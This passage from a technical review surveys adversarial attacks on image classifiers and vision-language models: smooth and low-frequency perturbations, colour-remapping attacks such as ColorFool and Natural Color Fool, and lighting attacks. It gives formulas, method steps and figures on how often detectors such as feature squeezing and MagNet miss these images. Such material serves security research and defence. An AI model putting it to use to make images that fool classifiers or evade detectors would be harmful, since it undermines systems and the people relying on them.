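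Unlike Dabouei and colleagues, they found no general gain when the attacker doesn't know the exact network. When the defender blurred images lightly before classifying them, the smooth attack succeeded on 68% and the ordinary one on 82%. The smooth perturbations were smaller, though. If only perturbations up to a size of 5 count, the smooth attack succeeded on 67% and the ordinary one on 50%.

### The magnification test

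Adversarial noise is often invisible only because it is faint. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether a person could see it after magnification, given only the altered picture. Their magnifier recalculates each pixel as

(pixel − local average) / (0.8 × local spread + 0.2 × spread of the whole image)

where spread means the standard deviation. The local average gives more weight to pixels that are nearby and similar in brightness, so it doesn't blur across outlines. Subtracting it removes the picture's main content. The division then amplifies what is left, most strongly in flat areas. If the whole image has a spread of 50, a patch of sky with a local spread of 1 has a divisor of 10.8, and a patch of grass with a local spread of 30 has a divisor of 34. The same noise therefore comes out about three times as strong in the sky.

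In the published example, magnified images from other attacks show obvious patterns, including the distinctive texture of a universal perturbation, but the magnified image from the smooth Carlini–Wagner attack looks like the magnified original.

This demonstration uses one photograph, which readers judge by eye, and gives no detection rate. Zhang and colleagues note that an algorithm might still find statistical evidence that a person misses. The attack allows noise in textured areas, and a steganalysis network such as SRNet can detect very faint noise. A low-frequency perturbation would probably pass the magnifier for a different reason. If it varies slowly enough, nearly all of it is in the local average, which the magnifier subtracts.

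### What smoothness costs the attacker

As in the four-pixel example, a smooth path to the boundary is longer than the shortest one unless the classifier's gradient is also smooth. On ImageNet, the two kinds of smoothing lengthen the path by similar factors, 1.8 for SmoothFool relative to DeepFool and 1.7 for image-guided smoothing relative to PGD.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to the low-frequency wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, and described the resulting perturbations as near-optimal. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the same results as a threefold increase in distortion. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if "threefold" refers to mean squared error, the measure the 2018 paper used, because tripling the squared error multiplies the L2 norm by only about 1.7.

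An attack can also be restricted to too few frequencies. Keeping only the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction leaves an attack on a 224 by 224 colour picture with 9,408 values to change, as *GSBA$^K$* (2025) notes, which is a sixteenth of the full number. If the space shrinks further, the success rate eventually falls because the space no longer contains a perturbation that works.

Searching a smaller space helps an attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs, because there are fewer directions to try. *GSBA$^K$*, an attack of this type, draws its trial perturbations from low frequencies. Sharma et al. (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that attacks restricted to low frequencies were faster to generate and transferred better to other networks. They attributed the benefit to the low frequencies themselves, not just to the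 smaller number of dimensions.

Smooth perturbations can still be visible. Dabouei and colleagues argue that people notice smooth changes less than noise of the same size, but Sharma et al. found low-frequency perturbations plainly visible at a bound of 16 grey levels. These findings are compatible because the perturbations Dabouei and colleagues made with SmoothFool averaged less than half a grey level on ImageNet. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) left low frequencies out of its attacks because the changes were visible, so its results don't measure how well those models withstand smooth perturbations.

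### Low frequencies in current vision models

In 2019, Sharma et al. reported that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. Newer models are still vulnerable to them. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tested frequency-restricted PGD attacks on the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, using 400 images and a bound of 8 grey levels. The attacks succeeded on 79.0% of images with low frequencies only, about two percentage points below the 81.3% reached without restriction. With high frequencies only, they succeeded on 82.3%.

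The low-frequency attack changed 95.5% of the model's answers. Random noise changed about half of them, whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or mixed. Part of the attack's success therefore reflects the model's instability, though the optimisation still made a large difference.

Vision transformers may be especially vulnerable to smooth perturbations. The survey *In Transformer We Trust* (2026) reports that they rely strongly on low-frequency phase, the positions of the broad light and dark areas in a picture. Small phase changes that people can't see reduced their accuracy sharply, while convolutional networks stayed relatively stable. *TESSER* (2025) crafts attacks on vision transformers for use against other networks and adds a term that rewards smoothness. Fourier analysis showed that this term pushed the perturbations towards low frequencies.

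In 2025, Chen and colleagues swapped frequencies between clean and adversarial images and recommended that detectors for convolutional networks concentrate on middle and high frequencies. They based this advice on images made with FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, which could use any frequency. SmoothFool fooled convolutional networks using perturbations with almost no high-frequency content, so a detector that follows this advice could miss them.

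In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) question whether perturbations should be divided into high and low frequencies. They built perturbations from Gabor functions, which are small patches of waves, each with its own position, direction and frequency. They used one ImageNet classifier to make adversarial images and tested them on others. The attack succeeded 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack and 32.8% for a version of PGD that works through the Fourier transform. On classifiers with defences, the rates were 63.4%, 30.9% and 32.1%, respectively.

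In the comparison, each attack's set of allowed perturbations had the same total volume. The limit on the largest change to a pixel could still differ between attacks, so some of the advantage may come from larger changes in particular places. Gabor patches can be broad and soft or fine and sharp, and one perturbation can contain both, so an attack that uses them may leave some pixel-level residual in one part of a picture and almost none in another.

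## How colour-space attacks are made

Colour-space attacks recolour an image by a rule, such as making every red a little more orange, and search for a rule that changes the classifier's prediction. Individual pixel values may change by 50 grey levels or more, but pixels that had similar colours generally still do. SmoothFool makes a similar kind of change at its widest blur, where it does little more than tint the image.

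Image files store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). This format mixes colour with brightness, so most of the attacks convert the image to another format, change the colours there and convert it back. They use three such colour spaces:

- HSV has hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful the pixel is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue amounts).
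- Lab has lightness L, a component a that runs from green to red, and a component b that runs from blue to yellow.
- CIELUV has lightness and two colour components, U and V.

Distances in Lab and CIELUV correspond roughly to how different two colours look to a person, while distances in RGB correspond only weakly.

### One shift of hue and saturation

The simplest attack, from Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation of every pixel. With all components on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

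new hue = (hue + δH) mod 1
new saturation = saturation + δS, clipped to between 0 and 1
new value = value

Hue wraps round because red lies at both 0 and 1. A dull red pixel with RGB values of 200, 100 and 100 has a hue of 0 and a saturation of 0.5. Shifting the hue by 1/3 turns it into a dull green with RGB values of 100, 200 and 100. Raising the saturation by 0.1 as well gives 80, 200 and 80.

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts. It draws the hue shift from the whole colour wheel. The saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each trial, since large saturation shifts make a picture look grey or garish. The attack uses only the label that the classifier outputs. Giving each pixel its own random hue could also fool a classifier, but Hosseini and Poovendran note that this produces visible noise.

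On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial, which shifts only the hue, succeeded on more than 14% of images. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so training against small pixel changes gave it almost no protection. VGG-16 trained on randomly shifted images had 69.1% accuracy under attack.

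### A learned map from old colours to new ones

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, generalise the idea. An ordinary attack adds a separate amount to every pixel, whereas a functional attack passes every pixel through the same function f:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The hue and saturation shift is a special case with two adjustable numbers. Their attack, ReColorAdv, has tens of thousands and finds them as follows:

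1. Lay a three-dimensional grid over all possible colours, and assign a new colour to each grid point.
2. For a pixel whose colour lies between grid points, blend the new colours of the eight surrounding points according to how near they are.
3. Keep each grid point's new colour within a fixed limit of its old one.
4. Adjust the grid by gradient descent, over 300 steps, to minimise the sum of an attack term and a smoothness term.

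The attack term works like the one in the Carlini–Wagner attack and penalises the map while the correct class still leads. The smoothness term adds up

‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖

over all pairs of neighbouring grid points g and h. Each entry compares how far two similar colours have moved. If the map lightens green, it should lighten yellow-green by about as much.

The smoothness term matters most on small images. The RGB version has 25 grid points along each colour axis, or 15,625 in total, while a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. Without this term, the attack could change the colours of many pixels almost independently, because those colours fall in different parts of the grid.

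In RGB, the attack can change each component by up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, roughly three times the common bound of 8 for noise. Laidlaw and Feizi found that people hardly notice changes of this size when they are uniform. The attack reduced a ResNet-32 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and to 3.0% in CIELUV, which also produced more realistic colours.

Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a much simpler map, with one curve for each RGB channel, like the tone curves in photo-editing software. It still reduced accuracy to 9.3% after 100 steps. Converting all images to greyscale didn't prevent the attack, because ReColorAdv can change lightness as well as colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on greyscale images fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

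An attacker can also recolour an image and then add ordinary noise. A network trained to resist noise of up to 8 grey levels had an accuracy of 50.6% under recolouring, 30.6% under noise and 8.9% under both. However, the noise would leave some of the pixel-level traces that recolouring avoids, so the combined attack might be easier to detect than recolouring alone.

### Natural ranges for each region

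Applying one colour change to the whole picture can turn the sky green or a face blue. To avoid this, ColorFool (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first divides the picture into regions with a segmentation network that recognises 150 categories. It leaves people unchanged and keeps vegetation, water and sky within natural colour ranges. Everything else may take any colour, since walls and curtains, for example, vary widely in colour.

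For each region, the attack computes

new colour = old colour + α · (0, Nₐ, N_b)

in Lab. The zero keeps lightness fixed. Nₐ and N_b are random shifts that apply to every pixel in the region, and α is the number of the current trial divided by the maximum number, so early trials make only small changes.

The permitted shifts depend on the colours already in the region. If the a values in a region of vegetation run from −40 to −10, Nₐ can lie between −88 and 10. After a full shift, every value is between −128 and 0, which is the green half of the scale. For sky, b must end up on the blue side. This rule works poorly for an orange sunset, which starts on the yellow side, because the attack always pushes it towards blue.

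On ImageNet, ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 on 91.7% of images. Without the restriction to natural colour ranges, it succeeded on 94.8%, so the restriction lowered its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Images made for ResNet-50 also fooled AlexNet 59.2% of the time and ResNet-18 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% and 12.3% for BIM. Only 11.4% of the images made for AlexNet fooled ResNet-50.

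The hue and saturation shift transferred even better, at 76.9% from ResNet-50 to AlexNet. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to its large changes across the whole image, which also make the colours unnatural. In one of their tests, detectors based on image filters flagged only about a quarter of the images from each attack.

### Colourisation models and colour libraries

Some attacks learn from data which colours look natural. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, remove an image's colours and have a neural network paint it again. The network, which other researchers had trained to colour black-and-white photographs, takes three inputs: the lightness of each pixel, some colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attack, called cAdv, leaves the lightness and the network unchanged and searches for

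(hints*, mask*) = argmin J(F(C(lightness, hints, mask)), t)

where C is the colourisation network, F is the classifier, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and J is the classifier's error when t counts as the right answer. Gradient descent changes the hints and the mask until the classifier reports t.

The colourisation network also estimates how ambiguous each colour is. A road is nearly always grey, but an umbrella could be almost any colour. The attack sorts the image's colours into eight clusters and takes its starting hints, usually 50, from the true colours of the least ambiguous clusters. This keeps the road close to grey and moves most of the change to the umbrella.

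Targeted cAdv attacks succeeded on more than 99.7% of images for each of three ImageNet classifiers. Bhattad and colleagues also tried the hue and saturation shift as a targeted attack on ResNet-50, and it succeeded on only 1.2%. The same method had succeeded on 35.4% of images on CIFAR-10, but adjusting only hue and saturation gives an attacker little control over which of a thousand classes the model predicts. Of the cAdv images made for ResNet-50, 28.6% also fooled DenseNet-121 and 31.0% fooled VGG-19, while BIM's rates were 17.3% and 13.0%.

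Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network itself, without hints. The colours became unrealistic, but they often matched the target class. In one picture a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the picture a tench, a kind of fish, although the car on the road was still plainly visible. Pictures of tench often include blue water, so the classifier had probably learned to associate blue with the fish.

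Natural Color Fool (NCF) takes its colours from a library instead. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, collected 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 types of thing from a set of labelled photographs. The attack draws one distribution for each type in the picture and mixes them in proportion to the areas they cover. It then recolours the image with

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

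where x is a pixel's colour in Lab, μ is the image's average colour and μ_H is the average colour of the mixture. T is a 3×3 matrix that gives the image's colours the same spread as the mixture. With a single channel, T would be the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the original has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the target has 130 and 30, T is 1.5 and a value of 103 becomes 134.5.

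The attack tests 50 mixtures on a classifier the attacker has access to and keeps the most effective one. It then adjusts each entry of T by up to 0.2 to make the attack stronger. It repeats the whole process ten times and keeps the best result. The segmentation helps choose the colours, but the formula applies the same map to the whole image, so no seams appear between regions.

Yuan and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. They gave the attacker full access to ResNet-18, then tested the finished images on the other classifiers, including DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got wrong.

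| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 32.8 |

Some of the lower rates are barely above the error on clean images. For instance, ColorFool raised DeiT-S's error by only 3.4 percentage points. NCF transfers best to all three other classifiers and also makes some of the largest colour changes.

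### What a colour map does to neighbouring pixels

Suppose that an attack changes one channel with a curve f whose slope is never steeper than L. For neighbouring pixels with values a and b,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|

If a equals b, the right-hand side is zero, so a flat area stays flat however far the curve moves it. If a and b differ, the curve can strengthen, weaken or reverse the edge between them, but the size of the difference grows by a factor of at most L.

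Two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 103. One attack may change each pixel independently by up to 8 levels. Another applies a curve with a slope of 1.05, f(v) = 112 + 1.05 · (v − 100), to both.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 103 | 3 |
| Independent changes | 108 | 95 | −13 |
| Colour curve | 112 | 115 | 3 |

The curve moves both pixels by 12 levels, more than the first attack's bound allows, but leaves the difference between them at 3. The second value is 115.15 before rounding.

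The 3×3 filter of Schöttle and colleagues cancels the constant part of the curve, so its residuals grow by only 5%. In the nine-pixel patch from the first section, the centre's residual would change from −0.75 to about −0.79 before rounding, compared with 7.25 after the chequered change. SPAM's counts of small differences would also change little.

With three channels, the bound applies to the distance between two colours, not to each channel separately. A colour map can move a difference from one channel to another. For example, a hue shift of 1/3 moves the red values into the green channel, the green values into the blue and the blue values into the red, so every difference between neighbouring pixels keeps its size but appears in another channel.

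Laidlaw and Feizi considered directly limiting the slope of the colour map but decided against it, because that would still allow a map that turns every colour into the same one, erasing the picture. Their smoothness penalty discourages steep maps but sets no maximum slope. In the RGB version, neighbouring grid points are 1/24 apart and each can move by up to 0.1, so the limits on movement alone would allow a slope of up to 5.8.

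### Where recolouring leaves traces

Steep maps are the clearest exception to the argument, and even the hue and saturation shift can be steep. In a grey wall, for example, adding 0.2 to the saturation turns invisible camera noise into coloured speckle. One pixel might have RGB values of (120, 120, 121) and its neighbour (121, 120, 120). Both look grey, but the first counts as a very pale blue and the second as a very pale red. The shift changes them to (96, 96, 121) and (121, 96, 96), so a difference of 1 level in the red channel becomes 25.

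Multiplying the saturation avoids this problem, because a value near zero stays near zero. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this in its random colour tests, with factors between 0.1 and 1.9. It also multiplies contrast by factors in the same range, and a factor of 1.9 nearly doubles every difference between neighbouring pixels.

Rounding leaves a fainter trace. A curve with a slope of 1.05 spreads 20 brightness steps over 21, so some output levels go unused. In the example above, 109 and 111 become 121 and 124, which are 3 levels apart instead of 2. A histogram of pixel values would show regular gaps. But ordinary photo editing produces the same gaps, so a detector that looks for them would also flag many harmless pictures.

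Clipping removes detail. The same curve would raise pixel values of 250 and 253 above the upper limit, so both become 255 and the difference between them disappears. Many such pixels together form an unnaturally even white area.

ColorFool can leave traces at the borders of its regions. If the segmentation misses the true edge of a wall by two pixels, a strip of wall keeps its old colour beside the recoloured part, which creates an edge that wasn't in the original image. Within a region, ColorFool shifts every pixel by the same amount in Lab. This preserves the differences between pixels in Lab, but the conversion back to RGB can stretch or clip them.

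The slope bound does not apply to cAdv, because the colourisation network can change the same colour differently in different parts of an image. Bhattad and colleagues found that cAdv's changes are smooth and mostly low-frequency within each object, but that it also produces blobs of colour with no matching change in brightness. Such blobs are rare in natural photographs, where most colour changes occur along edges. A detector that uses only brightness would probably miss them, while one that uses colour might learn to recognise them.

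A smooth colour map can also produce a perturbation that isn't smooth. In gravel where pixels alternate between 100 and 140, the curve with a slope of 1.05 adds 12 to the darker pixels and 14 to the lighter ones, so the perturbation alternates from pixel to pixel, unlike SmoothFool's. Laidlaw and Feizi found that too fine a grid for lightness could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

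Some attacks measure colour differences in a perceptual colour space but still change every pixel separately. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that replaces the norm with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. The changes may be harder to see, but neighbouring pixels need not change alike, so the slope argument is no reason to expect weak residuals.

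### Does a recoloured image keep its meaning?

An altered image is adversarial only if a person would still give it the original label. Hosseini and Poovendran rely on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Most people would still call a blue apple an apple. The argument suits CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are vehicles and animals not defined by their colour. However, Hosseini and Poovendran didn't test it by asking people to label the altered images.

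The argument is weaker for ImageNet, where one of the thousand classes is Granny Smith, a green variety of apple. If an attack turns a Granny Smith red, a person might reasonably name another variety, and a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. In some tasks, colour also determines the answer, such as judging whether a traffic light is red or a tomato is ripe.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a stricter definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. It assumes that the classifier labelled the original correctly, and sets three conditions:

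1. The label that most people would give is the same for the original and the altered image.
2. The classifier gives the altered image a different label.
3. People rate altered images as about as genuine as unaltered ones, within a set margin.

The blue apple could meet the first two conditions but would fail the third, so it is an adversarial example only under the looser definition.

To test the third condition, Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people to evaluate six attacks. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All the attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The table shows the three colour attacks and AdvPP, which uses an image generator and produced the most genuine-looking images of the six.

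| Attack | Success rate | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Every attack missed the 0.2-point margin by a large amount. NCF fooled the classifier most often but had the lowest rating. The language model GPT-4o, which gave its own ratings, also marked about nine in ten colour-attack images as modified.

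Earlier studies had been more favourable to the attacks. Bhattad and colleagues showed people an original and its cAdv version side by side for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the cAdv version 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yuan and colleagues used an automatic quality score, on which NCF images scored 4.94 and clean images 5.03. Fazlija and colleagues found that such automatic measures can be badly misleading, and that several of these measures together ranked NCF as the best of the six attacks.

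The target classifier may explain part of the disagreement. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that attacks need stronger changes to fool a robust classifier, and that earlier papers may have shown their best-looking examples. Their participants had also practised on image pairs that included crude recolourings, so they knew what to look for.

Fazlija and colleagues didn't ask participants to name the object, so none of this establishes whether the images keep their meaning. In their own illustration, the original image belongs to the class "green lizard", and the NCF version has prominent red colouring. The shape is still recognisable as a lizard, but a person who saw only the altered picture would have less reason to choose the green species.

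A visible change may not hinder the attacker. If a service classifies uploaded photographs without human review, nobody will notice that the colours look wrong. A detector for such a service has to cover recoloured images whether or not they meet the third condition.

### Colour and lighting attacks on vision-language models

Colour attacks on systems that combine images with text go back at least to cAdv, which Bhattad and colleagues also used to change chosen words in automatic captions. To test general vision-language models, *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs 493 images with questions whose answers don't depend on colour, and adds nine recoloured versions of each image. Each version shifts the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, the object the question is about or the largest unrelated area. Human reviewers removed images whose recolouring looked unnatural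 or made too little difference, which reduces the risk that a new colour changes the right answer.

A model passed an image only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, the small LLaVA-OV-0.5B passed 38.7% of the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 74.4% and InternVL2.5-26B passed 83.0%. Some failures were mistakes on the original image, so the failure rates overstate the effect of colour. But Liang and colleagues used fixed colour shifts, and an attacker could search for the worst one. Asking models to reason step by step made them more robust.

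Changing the light in a scene is closely related to changing its colours. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack, which describes the lighting with adjustable parameters and uses a relighting model to render the result. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) compares this attack with two older methods and a new one designed to work with real lights. The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage.

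| Model | No attack | Natural light attack | Shadow attack | Illumination transformation | Semantic lighting (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 68 | 67 | 48 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 39 | 44 | 19 | 3 |
| BLIP-2 | 54 | 53 | 54 | 33 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 64 | 62 | 44 | 15 |

The older light and shadow attacks had little effect on most of the models, but the 2026 attack reduced each model's performance by at least 38 percentage points.

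Light multiplies a surface's brightness by a factor that varies with position. In an evenly lit area, this works like a colour curve with a constant slope, so a surface of uniform colour stays uniform. But at the edge of a beam, neighbouring pixels on the same surface receive different amounts of light. The 2026 attack illuminates a triangular region, and where the triangle's sides cross a uniform wall or road, they may create edges that a detector of pixel differences could pick up.

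## How often detectors catch smooth and colour changes

Smooth perturbations and colour maps leave little pixel-level noise, so detectors that look for noise should miss many of them. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this when they introduced ColorFool, using feature-squeezing detectors, which filter an image and flag it if filtering changes the classifier's probabilities too much.

The test used 14 filter settings: colour depths of 1 to 7 bits, median smoothing with windows 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide, and JPEG compression at qualities of 25, 50, 75 and 100. For each setting, the researchers chose the threshold that flags 5% of clean images from a training set. The table gives the results for all the filters together against attacks on a ResNet-50 that recognises 60 kinds of private scene.

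| Attack | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% |
| BIM | 95% |
| SparseFool | 89% |
| TI-BIM (BIM with blurred gradients) | 81% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 27% |
| ColorFool | 25% |

TI-BIM blurs the gradient before each step but still moves every pixel by the full step, up or down, so its perturbation tends to consist of even patches with abrupt borders. The filters' detection rate was 14 percentage points lower for TI-BIM images than for BIM images, which suggests that even partial smoothing helps an attacker. The test did not include SmoothFool or any other perturbation that is smooth throughout.

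JPEG compression was generally the most effective of the three filters. After the most effective filter, the classifier restored the original label to about 70% of DeepFool and SparseFool images, but the colour attacks still succeeded on more than 60% of images. Shamsabadi and colleagues believe that the colour attacks survive filtering because their perturbations have low spatial frequencies.

### What the 5% threshold leaves open

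The 5% false-positive rate applies to each of the 14 settings separately. If one alarm is enough to flag an image, the combined rate could be anywhere from 5% to 70%, depending on how often the settings flag the same clean photographs. The ColorFool paper does not report the combined rate.

The figures for DeepFool, BIM, SparseFool and TI-BIM are all above 70%, so the filters detect these attacks even in the worst case. The figures for the colour attacks are too low to show this. The combination flags 25% of ColorFool images, and if it also flags 25% of clean photographs, it does not detect the attack at all.

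Results for single filters show more clearly how strong the signal is. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019) reports each filter separately, again with thresholds set for 5% false positives. The table shows the percentage of images flagged for attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Attack | 4-bit colour | 7-bit colour | 2×2 median | 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99 | 88 | 99 | 92 |
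| DeepFool | 48 | 11 | 62 | 55 |
| FGSM | 24 | 10 | 40 | 31 |
| SparseFool | 13 | 12 | 42 | 9 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 11 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| EdgeFool | 4 | 3 | 32 | 13 |

Across six filters and two datasets, the detection rate for hue and saturation shifts was 6% to 14% on ResNet-50 and 5% to 10% on AlexNet. Most of these rates are above the 5% rate for clean images, so the filters have some ability to detect these shifts, but even the best filter flagged shifted images less than three times as often as clean ones.

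EdgeFool, the attack in the last row, works like the sharpening tool in a photo editor. A neural network separates an image into broad structure and fine detail, and the attack amplifies the detail in the lightness channel until the classifier errs, leaving the colours unchanged. Median smoothing removes some of the added detail and catches up to a third of the images. Reducing the colour depth flags them less often than it flags clean photographs, so the classifier's wrong answers on EdgeFool images are more stable under this filter than its answers on clean photographs.

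### Attacks made from photo filters

*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) describes an attack built from imitations of five Instagram filters. Clarendon, for example, brightens light areas and darkens dark ones, while Reyes reduces saturation and brightens the picture to make it look old-fashioned. The attack applies the same sequence of filters to every image. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the sequence, and a second one nested inside it sets each filter's intensity and how strongly to blend the result with the original.

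The search is designed to fool the classifier as often as possible while triggering feature squeezing as rarely as possible. Baia and colleagues ran it on 200 CIFAR-10 images and then applied the finished sequence to 9,800 others. They tried three methods for the inner search.

| Inner search | Images that fooled the classifier | Share of those that feature squeezing flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 63.8% | 3.4% |
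| Evolution strategy | 63.7% | 3.5% |
| Random changes with a tournament | 56.3% | 4.5% |

The success rates are lower than those of many other attacks, but Baia and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should exclude images that a detector would block. With the genetic algorithm, about 62% of the test images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Xu and colleagues reported an 84.5% detection rate for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10. At that rate, an attack that always fooled the classifier would get only 15.5% of its images past the detector.

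However, the attacker could see the detector's verdicts during the search, so these rates don't show how often feature squeezing would flag filter attacks made without that access. Baia and colleagues also took the detector's threshold from published settings and reported no false-positive rate. If the usual false-positive rate of 5% applied to their classifier, the detector flagged successful attacks less often than clean images.

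### Compression, denoising and greyscale

Yuan and colleagues, who introduced Natural Color Fool, measured how well colour attacks survive several ways of cleaning an image. They made the adversarial images using the classifier Inception-v3, cleaned them, and gave them to a second classifier, VGG-19. Two of the cleaning methods are neural networks. ComDefend compresses and restores images, and NRP is trained to remove perturbations. The table gives the percentage of images that VGG-19 misclassified.

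| Attack | No cleaning | JPEG | ComDefend | NRP | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 11.4 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 26.7 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 45.8 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 33.6 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9 | 26.9 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 34.4 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 27.8 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 31.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 37.9 |

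Yuan and colleagues point out that cleaning the images often makes their attack more successful. But much of this effect isn't specific to attacks. JPEG compression raised the error by 6.0 percentage points on unattacked images and by 4.9 to 10.3 points on attacked ones, so it evidently damages all the images somewhat and leaves the recolouring in place.

These figures are error rates, not detection rates. They still matter for detectors that compare the classifier's outputs before and after filtering, because such detectors work best when the filter undoes the attack. JPEG, ComDefend and NRP show little sign of undoing it.

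Greyscale conversion, by contrast, brings the error for cAdv to within 1.1 percentage points of the error on clean images, because cAdv leaves the lightness of every pixel unchanged and the greyscale copy is nearly the same as that of the original. A detector could therefore compare the classifier's predictions for an image and its greyscale copy. Yuan and colleagues did not test such a detector, but their figures suggest that it would wrongly flag many clean images. Converting clean images to greyscale raises VGG-19's error from 11.4% to 26.7%, so its prediction must change on at least 15.3% of them. The detector would also be unreliable against ReColorAdv, which can change lightness as well as colour.

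### MagNet and odd colours

A detector can learn what ordinary images look like and flag those that don't fit, instead of looking for noise. MagNet (Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, 2017) does this with autoencoders, networks that learn to encode an image and then reproduce it. They train only on clean images, so they should reproduce ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. MagNet flags an image if the reproduction differs too much from it. Otherwise, it gives the classifier the reproduction instead of the original, which may remove any remaining perturbation.

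Dabouei and colleagues tested SmoothFool against defences including MagNet. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without using knowledge of the defences. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack fooled the defended classifier. The widths refer to SmoothFool's blur, in pixels.

| Defence | SmoothFool, width 1 | SmoothFool, width 3 | SmoothFool, width 5 | Hue and saturation shift | BIM | DeepFool |
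|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD images | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 61.4 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| Training on SmoothFool images (width 1) | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 37.2 |
| HGD (denoiser) | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 | 46.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| MagNet | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 8.9 |

Subtracting these fooling rates from 100% does not give detection rates, because an attack can also fail when the defence repairs the image or when the image never fooled the classifier. Without a defence, the hue and saturation shift succeeded on 89.1% of images. MagNet reduced this to 25.1%, but the table doesn't show how many of the stopped attacks it flagged. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet flagged less than 1% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at a bound of 16, so the low fooling rate for BIM here may come mostly from repair.

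MagNet stopped many more colour shifts than HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser. HGD is a network trained to remove adversarial noise, guided by the classifier's internal response. A recoloured apple contains no such noise, so HGD has little to remove. MagNet uses an autoencoder, which may reproduce a blue apple badly if it was trained mostly on red and green ones. If it turned a pixel with RGB values of 60, 90 and 200 into one with 110, 90 and 150, the error would be 50 grey levels in two channels, compared with only a few levels for faint noise.

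Dabouei and colleagues similarly suggest that large shifts in hue and saturation push an image outside the range of natural images that MagNet has learned. The size of the change may also matter. Their colour shifts were larger than their smooth perturbations, and SmoothFool became less successful against MagNet when increasing the blur width from 3 to 5 made its perturbations larger.

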